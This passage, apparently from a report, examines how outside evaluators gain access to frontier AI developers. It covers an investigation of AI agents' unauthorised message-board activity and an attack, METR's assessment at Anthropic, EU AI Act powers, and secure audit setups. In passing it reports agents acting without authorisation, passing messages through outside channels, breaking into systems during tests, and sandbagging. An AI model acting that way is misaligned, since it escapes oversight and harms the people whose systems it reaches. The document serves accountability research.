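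This is unusually good evidence that fuller access changes what an investigation finds. The same three investigators examined the same incident, but the share of activity they could see rose from about 30 percent to about 90 percent. They also had two more days and could build on their earlier work, so the added records may not explain the whole improvement. But even with more time, they could not have identified who wrote a message from the original records if the author's transcript was missing.

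Nothing in the investigators' account suggests that OpenAI selected the first set to mislead them, and OpenAI gave them more each time they came. What it provided was still incomplete, as Huawei's source code had been. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, the published account would have been based on less than a third of the activity. The investigators would have warned readers about the gaps, as they did in their early drafts, but they could not have said what was missing.

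### Tracing a hundred messages

To find out how much was missing, the investigators compared the messages on the board with the transcripts. If the transcripts were complete, they should contain the action that posted each message.

1. They drew 100 messages at random from those sent between 7 and 13 July, leaving out pieces of files.
2. For each message, they told an AI agent to search every transcript for the exact action that wrote it, and to try other methods if it failed.
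3. They counted how many messages the agent could trace, and looked at why it had failed on the others.

The agent found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it found only an agent that had apparently written the message or a script that had posted it. In most of these six cases, the transcript ended too early or a reset of the agent's computing environment had wiped part of the record. The agent could not find an author for one message.

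Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents in their set accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. Because many transcripts had small gaps, they estimated that the set captured a bit over 90 percent of the activity.

One of the 100 sampled messages could not be traced. The method used earlier for rare failures gives 95 percent confidence that agents outside the set wrote fewer than about 4.7 percent of the messages. "Well over 95 percent" is a reasonable best estimate, but slightly more than can be established from the sample at that confidence level. The same method gives a lower limit of about 87 percent for exact matches, based on the 93 found. Both lower limits, about 95 and 87 percent, are far above 30 percent, so the check was precise enough for its purpose.

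It would miss any agent that took part in the attack without using the message board, because that agent would appear in neither record. The investigators also found agents passing information through other channels, such as outside file-sharing services, but their searches suggested that these channels carried only a small part of the traffic.

OpenAI had also supplied both records. The full copy of the board had about 20 million entries. The investigators worked with the 1.2 million that began with the agents' usual marker for a message, and reviewed the rest with an OpenAI researcher to confirm that they did not look like messages. A company that wanted to hide something could, in theory, remove the same events from both the board and the transcripts. This would be difficult to do consistently across so much material, but the check is still better suited to catching a convenient or careless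 selection of records than a determined cover-up.

Huawei's reviewers found gaps by compiling source code, which an AI auditor usually can't do. An AI auditor can instead ask for two kinds of record that should agree, such as usage logs and billing data, and trace a random sample from one to the other. A hundred items were enough here, and the investigators did not need the developer's permission to draw conclusions from them.

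### What the investigators had to take on trust

Some facts in the investigation came only from OpenAI, and Wijk and colleagues usually marked them by writing that OpenAI "stated" or "attested" them.

| What OpenAI told the investigators | What they could do about it |
|---|---|
| The transcripts were unredacted | They noticed no signs of redaction |
| The main board held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised messages within the software supply system | It fitted what they had seen, but they did not check it carefully |
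| The internal model was for research and not for release | They described no independent check |
| Exact times for individual actions would take too long to reconstruct | They worked out approximate times themselves |
| OpenAI's own monitoring had so far found no notable cases of severe deception | They ran their own searches, which could not rule it out |

If the first statement were false, the conclusions could change, because the investigators' account of the agents' motives depends on the agents' chains of thought. The statement about the model's purpose matters less to what happened in July.

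The investigators also had another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, do most of the analysis, because nobody could read 1,300 transcripts of that length in six days. They used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. The same model had run about 5 percent of the agents on the board. It wrote well over a thousand pages, which the investigators spot-checked but could not fully verify.

Sol made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. They thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, and Greenblatt half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation", according to Jackson and Ford. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was reading, so it may have made them look better intentioned or more impressive than they were. The investigators saw no case of Sol lying about its findings, but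 they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

A model from another company would have had less of a conflict of interest, but OpenAI probably would have refused to let a competitor's system process the raw reasoning of OpenAI's model. More investigators or more time would have been simpler to arrange. By the third visit, a lack of records was no longer the main constraint. The investigators ran 12 searches for specific kinds of behaviour across all the transcripts, and for three of them they lacked the time to read much of the resulting analysis.

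OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the internal model. Wijk and colleagues stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it in the text. Readers could therefore be reasonably sure they had the main reasons for the findings, though they could not see the transcripts.

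### Assurances and supplements

Evaluators had less to work with a year earlier. METR's 2025 assessment of GPT-5 relied partly on written assurances from OpenAI, and METR could only judge whether they were plausible. Written assurances have some value because the company cannot easily deny later that it gave them. But if the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had received a written assurance that their 285 transcripts covered the incident, they could not have discovered the 30 percent figure.

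METR did similar work for other models that autumn. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions a review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk and an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release.

By early 2026, METR was getting more of the evidence behind companies' claims. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), a review of part of an Anthropic risk report, Anthropic supplied a private supplement containing its internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research, and the questions it had asked staff in a survey. METR had also seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. This was considerably better than an assurance alone, but Anthropic still wrote the report and chose what went into the supplement, which makes it easier for a reviewer to spot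 weak arguments than missing facts.

METR could test models directly in a pilot exercise that began in February 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions, so it needed access to unreleased models rather than the versions available to customers.

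### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They conducted about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff. METR took no payment but, as at OpenAI, accepted free use of the company's models.

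*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's summary of what Anthropic let it see. Anthropic shared measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power that went into each area, test scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. The list does not include model weights, and it is hard to see how they would have helped. The important access was to unpublished results and conversations with staff.

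METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. AP (2026) reported more broadly that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before, without limiting the claim to well-specified tasks.

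We can see roughly how much the unpublished results added to one part of this estimate. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into a single score. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate, published by Anthropic with one of its models, put the acceleration at about 1.7 times. METR's estimate, which included the most recent internal models, was higher, at about 1.9. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimate, which had a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

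When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its competitors do. If the scores were too low, access to more of the company's figures would not by itself have corrected them.

The private version of Anthropic's August risk report, which METR read, revealed more than the published one. In the published version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied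 an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

The public statement sounded much surer than the private one, though it wasn't false. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider who saw only the public version would have had much less reason to question whether the models were still below the threshold.

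### Evidence that readers could not see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. This is believable, because details of how a leading company trains its models would be valuable to its competitors. It also means that the evidence most useful for judging acceleration is often what a company most wants to keep secret.

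METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended heavily on it. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. According to Mowshowitz, the missing material included METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

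The table shows readers where the gaps are, as Second Sight's list of missing Post Office files did. In the Horizon case, though, the investigators had not seen the files either. METR had seen the redacted evidence, so readers had to trust METR, much as a verifier trusts a developer's statement. METR admitted that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were quite unsure how to combine it, so other experts might have interpreted it differently.

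Neither the OpenAI nor the Anthropic arrangement was plainly better. The OpenAI investigation had less complete data and a weaker analyst, Sol, but readers could see more of the reasoning behind its conclusions. The evaluators at Anthropic had wider access to company figures but could publish less of what had persuaded them.

### Which terms applied

Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the company could not veto what the six evaluators published. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that they had company equipment, desks and internal tools, and that Anthropic could require redactions of certain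 sensitive findings.

These narrower terms did not cover the acceleration assessment, which METR published three weeks later. METR wrote that for this assessment Anthropic could redact *any* non-public information. The work had begun in August, two months before the announcement, so an older and broader agreement presumably governed it. The heavy redactions therefore don't show how Anthropic will use its narrower right to redact. However, a company could describe details of its training as sensitive under either set of terms, so the first reports from the embedded team will be a better guide to what Anthropic withholds than the wording of the terms.

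The new access should also be wider. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) that embedded evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to employees. An evaluator who is present when staff make a decision does not have to reconstruct it from whatever the company later supplies. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

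The consulting firm Accenture will be one of Anthropic's evaluators, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this kind of work. Anthropic's October announcement said that evaluators should not be financially dependent on the company they evaluate. The joint investment is in tension with that principle, although Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, and Anthropic says that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. SecureBio is also an evaluator, and Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

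OpenAI announced its own terms in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It had agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Such a request would matter a lot if an assessor had found a fault in a model that OpenAI was about to release, though it might matter little for a study of long-term trends.

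Goodfire specialises in interpretability, so its work may depend on white-box access in a way the earlier investigations did not. The Hugging Face investigators relied on records and staff, and METR's assessment of acceleration relied on unpublished results and staff. Both cases support access to a company's files and the people who can explain them, but not a general demand for model weights.

### The case for voluntary access, and the critics' reply

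OpenAI and Anthropic gave this access voluntarily, and both can point to benefits. OpenAI wrote that the outside assessment had informed its analysis of the incident. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this unpublished evidence and tell the public what they conclude.

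Wijk and colleagues thought it very valuable for outsiders to arrive while a company was still investigating. OpenAI's researchers were forthcoming and collected new data on request. METR depends on good relations with companies and doesn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident.

The investigators wrote that these concerns had affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. A verifier contracted by a government customer would have less reason to worry about whether the developer would invite it back.

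Jackson and Ford credited OpenAI with bringing in respected researchers, but objected that the company had decided who the investigators were and what they saw. The objection is hard to dispute on scope, because OpenAI set the dates and agreed to no question about its own conduct. The missed alert of 27 June shows why leaving out its conduct was a serious omission. On evidence, the objection is fairer for the first two visits than for the last, when the investigators proposed the kind of search they wanted and could measure what it had missed.

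Under IEEE 1012, the investigators were financially independent in one sense, since METR took no fee, although it accepted the free credits. They had not helped develop the models, but their main tool belonged to the developer. They clearly lacked managerial independence, since OpenAI set the dates and could redact the report.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, goes further and argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that the company cannot take away. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to decline the audit. Gyges wrote this in September, before METR disclosed that its assessment depended on redacted evidence and that Anthropic's models might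 have crossed a warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please the company would probably not have published either statement.

That answers the criticism about bias better than the criticisms about staff and authority. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot make its supervisors leave. Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, agrees with the critics on this point and has written that nobody should have to rely on companies to invite investigators or share data voluntarily.

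## Legal powers, trade secrets and security: the terms on which internal access can be given

OpenAI and Anthropic gave evaluators access voluntarily, but in the European Union a public authority can demand access to a model even if the developer objects. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, gives this power to the European Commission, the EU's executive, whose AI Office does the work. The power covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

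### What the European Commission can demand

Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can start by requesting the records that the Act requires developers to keep, plus any other information it needs to check compliance. It can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Second Sight could not threaten the Post Office with fines and could do little more than list the files it was missing. But fines deter incomplete answers only if someone notices the omissions, so the Commission would still need checks like the one that matched OpenAI's transcripts with its message board.

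The European Commission's text of *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself on either of two grounds. One is that the documents were not enough to judge compliance. The other is to investigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". (An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another.)

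The term "source code" poorly describes what an AI auditor needs, because the training code doesn't show what the finished model will do. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, is more specific about what the Commission can ask for, listing the weights, the servers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. The Commission's access can include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do.

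The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a developer could presumably contest a demand for weights if queries to the model would be enough. The regulation also does not require the results to be published. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, had asked for published summaries. Without them, the public could learn less from a compulsory evaluation than it did from METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic.

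The power to demand documents has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 91*, and so has the power to evaluate models. The detailed regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

In the Commission's first known step, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic in October for more information about models that had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales.

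Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Some argue that an exemption for research excludes such testing. If they are right, the Commission's powers would be weakest before a model's release, when an evaluation could prevent the most harm.

### Source code as a last resort

The Act has a stricter rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. National authorities supervise most of these systems. The European Commission's text of *Article 74* gives them full access, as far as their work requires it, to a system's documentation and the data used to train and test it. They can see the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only if checks based on the developer's data and documents "have been exhausted or proved insufficient".

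This order makes some sense. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, samples of training data exposed a planted loyalty that questioning had missed, and sharing data need not put the weights at risk. But the second condition is a problem when the developer's documents are wrong but look fine. NASA had no obvious reason to think its information about Toyota's memory protection was insufficient, and an authority in the same position might never meet the condition for seeing more.

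Article 74 also doesn't mention weights, so a national authority's right to experiment on them is less clear than the Commission's. Nobody will test the rule soon, because an amendment to the Act postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others.

### Pledges in America and limits in trade agreements

Congress has not passed a law that gives auditors access to AI models, and the FRONTIER Act and the draft SAFE AI Act are still proposals. Illinois will require audits of large AI developers from 2028. For now, evaluators in the United States depend mainly on companies' promises. For example, according to Anthropic, companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

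A company's contracts can grant less access than it promised. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to give embedded evaluators the same access as an employee. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the four agreements OpenAI signed in November but argued that they fall short of that pledge.

Trade agreements can also restrict what a government demands from foreign companies. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, bars each government from requiring access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for importing, selling or using software from the other two countries. Regulators and courts can still demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, provided they protect it from unauthorised disclosure.

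A regulator investigating one model could probably use this exception. A rule requiring every foreign developer to hand over its code before selling anything would be much harder to defend. A private auditor could probably use the exception only when working on behalf of a regulator or court. It is also unclear whether the ban protects model weights, since they are not written as source code.

### What evaluators may publish

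Companies worry about what evaluators will do with the secrets they learn. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But in October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication. Its two sources, both familiar with the talks, said the companies feared that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals.

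Anthropic's and OpenAI's positions seem to have changed quickly. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently moved past this demand. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. With new firms, it said it keeps a right to review and approve reports while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can disclose that it made large cuts.

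Anthropic's exception for new firms matters because a new firm has no reputation to protect it in a dispute, and Anthropic decides when the learning period ends.

The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. In METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, for example, the figures that best showed the acceleration were also useful to competitors.

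When the European Commission opens proceedings that could end in a fine, it can require a company to justify its claim of secrecy for each document, supply a version without the secrets, and briefly describe each redaction. If the company fails to do this, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. An evaluator's contract could include a similar rule, which would make vague claims of secrecy harder to sustain without making real secrets publishable.

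Another answer, suggested by Brundage and colleagues, is for auditors to publish a summary or redacted report and send the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. This works only if the board or regulators are willing to act on findings the public can't see.

According to Reuters, the two sides also discussed having company staff watch embedded evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The ban would be a fairly mild precaution if it applied to individuals, but if it applied to organisations, METR would have to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic and would lose the chance to compare them.

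Observers could do more damage, because employees may be less frank in an interview if a colleague is listening, and a company that sees an auditor's tests can prepare its models for them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy from the developer, since without it outsiders can't fully trust their independence or results. The Commission's power to switch off logging serves the same purpose.

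### Keeping the weights on the company's servers

Theft of the weights would be worse than a leaked finding, because the thief could run the model and remove its safeguards. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, think leaks by evaluators are unlikely but describe several ways that access could cause harm. An evaluator could work out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters learns how to get round them, and that knowledge would help an attacker. An evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally pass know-how between them.

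They divide access into three levels.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | A model with much greater abilities than the last |
| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | A step-change in abilities, or a release decision that depends on the result |

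The levels are meant to clarify the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code promise evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these phrases to AL1, AL2 and AL3. If they are right, a company could apparently comply with the code by only letting evaluators query the model and giving them a little information.

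A few days of white-box access may be less useful than a month of ordinary queries, particularly if the evaluator has to learn the company's tools first. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Most of the safeguards that Charnock and colleagues recommend already exist in other industries. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model is hiding its knowledge of how to attack computer networks. A secure arrangement might work like this:

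1. The company and the auditor agree in writing on the question and on the operations the auditor may run. The company names one employee to make the practical arrangements.
2. The company loads the model onto a separate group of its own servers. It also calculates a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file.
3. The auditor works in a secure room at the company, using a temporary account that opens only the material the audit needs and closes automatically.
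4. The auditor writes programs and sends them to the servers through a controlled interface. These programs can run prompts, read activations, calculate gradients and fine-tune a copy of the model on examples of network attacks. The interface has no command for downloading the weights.
5. The interface limits how many raw numbers it sends back, because a large collection could reveal the model's design. The auditor trains any probes on the servers and sees their scores.
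6. The auditor takes away test scores, summary statistics and short excerpts, after both sides have checked them. The weights, the fine-tuned copies and the bulk of the activations never leave the company.
7. The company deletes the fine-tuned copies, and the auditor keeps the fingerprint to compare with the model that the company later releases.

The controlled interface, the temporary account and the secure room appear in the paper. The fingerprint, the limit on raw numbers and the joint check are extra precautions that fit the same approach. Barr's team read Toyota's source code in a similar secure room.

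This arrangement answers most of the objection about theft, but it protects the auditor less well than the company, because the auditor has to trust that the interface is running the right model. A dishonest developer could return answers from a safer model and supply a false fingerprint. Goyal and colleagues' detectors were far from reliable at catching even a simpler version of this trick. Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing its weights. Charnock and colleagues think such tools probably need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for large computations.

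Security also takes staff time, and the people who could set up the interface may be busy with the next release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the benefits might outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often volunteer for outside assessments. But most companies volunteered for much shallower access than AL3, so their willingness is weak evidence that they would find AL3 worthwhile.

### Access as a favour

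An evaluator who needs the company's permission to return has a reason to go easy on it. The investigators at OpenAI admitted that such concerns had affected some of their judgment calls. A commenter on the post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* thought that evaluators' fear of losing access was a much better criticism than their personal ties to AI companies.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets five conditions. Evaluators should be independent of the company and have full editorial control. Companies should bring in several organisations with different expertise. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms of access, and companies should not retaliate against them for unflattering conclusions. Evaluators should also have access equivalent to that of the company's highly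 privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties. Several signatories lead organisations that do this work, including Transluce, one of OpenAI's assessors, so they would benefit from the access as well as have to meet the conditions.

The Forum would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect a short list of interests. Anthropic's right to remove any non-public information from METR's acceleration assessment would not meet this condition. But the list includes "critical interests in intellectual property", so Anthropic might have been able to justify many of the same cuts.

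To guard against retaliation, the signatories ask for protection from lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Both would help, but neither guarantees that the company will invite the evaluator back.

Joe Bak-Coleman has criticised the Forum's rules on conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines AEF-1, a separate and more detailed standard that the letter recommends as an example. Evaluators using AEF-1 are asked whether their staff work for the company at the time of the evaluation, but not about recent jobs or pending offers. By contrast, the journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests over the previous four years. One member of METR's team on the acceleration assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet METR could correctly answer "No" to the AEF-1 question. Bak-Coleman learned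 of the talks from METR's own disclosures, so the fault lies mainly in the question.

AEF-1 also does not explicitly bar an evaluator controlled by a competitor of the company being assessed. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the assessment on that ground alone. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

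Better disclosure rules could fix these gaps fairly easily. They would do less about Bak-Coleman's further objection that AEF-1 can't address how the prospect of future access affects an evaluator's present work, since an evaluator can declare every payment and job offer and still want to be invited back.

Independent funding would not by itself end evaluators' dependence on developers for access. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that AI companies pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator depends on a single company. When Anthropic announced that it would pay Accenture, it said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. But METR takes no fee from the companies it assesses and still depends on them for access. Ending that dependence requires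 someone other than the company to decide who gets access.

In the EU, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. The developer may object to an expert's independence or competence but can't choose a replacement. The Commission has to consider any contracts the expert has had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, but such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify the expert. By comparison, the EU's medicines agency restricts experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years.

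Uuk thought the Commission's draft criteria were too weak, and the final version adds a compulsory declaration of interests. But Uuk also proposed letting experts move directly from AI companies into evaluation until August 2028, because so few people have the skills. A strict rule against past ties might leave the Commission with independent experts who can't interpret what they find.

### Turning access into evidence

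Another objection, fairly summarised by the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), is that an evaluator with a desk, a company laptop and a thousand internal documents may still be unable to say whether a model is safe. The auditors in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game could read the models' activations but still misjudged most of the models. The whole field has this problem. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about the state of the science as well as about evaluators' independence.

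Access can make a weak audit look stronger. A company can truthfully announce that it let outside auditors go anywhere in its offices, and readers may assume that the auditors checked everything they saw.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising evaluations around safety claims. The developer states a claim, and the evaluator tries to verify or disprove it and reports the result publicly. For example, a company might claim that its monitoring would catch an AI agent that tried to copy its own weights. An evaluator could ask for the monitoring logs, plant harmless attempts and count how many the system caught. This would not require access to the model's training data. If the company refused to supply the logs, readers would know which claim remained untested.

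Apollo, one of OpenAI's assessors, warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight. Its method is a good way to avoid giving access without a clear purpose. But a developer that chooses the claims can leave out an awkward subject, much as the questions OpenAI agreed to included none about its own missed alert. An evaluator therefore needs the right to add its own claims.

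### Matching access to the assurance claimed

*Frontier AI Auditing* ties the depth of an auditor's access to how much assurance the audit is meant to give. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They recommend the lowest, AAL-1, as the baseline for all developers of the most capable models, and want the few leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. At AAL-2, an auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to change the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

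These assurance levels differ from the access levels of Charnock and colleagues, which describe what an evaluator receives. An auditor with full white-box access to one model (AL3) but no view of the company's other systems or decisions might still reach only a low assurance level.

The access Brundage and colleagues propose includes model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. They want it to be "proportional" to the audit's scope and to the assurance the audit is meant to give. This fits the experimental evidence fairly well, since internals helped with some questions and added little to others. Proportional access would also discourage a company from using a few days of queries to support a sweeping claim of safety.

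They suggest that material too sensitive to share directly be shown on site to only part of the audit team, or summarised by an AI model. Summaries need more caution, because an auditor who received only a summary could not check it against the original material, as the investigators at OpenAI could when they used an AI model to analyse transcripts.

Brundage and colleagues' proposal lets a developer decide whether to be audited and which level to aim for, unless a law, a customer or an insurer requires an audit. They acknowledge that developers now have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. They recommend standard terms to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and an official body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Neither measure would require a company to give auditors access to its files.

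They also want governments to write audit requirements into their purchasing rules. An agency that required AAL-2 before choosing a supplier would have the bargaining power that the Pentagon lost in the engine example, because a developer that refused could lose the contract to a competitor.
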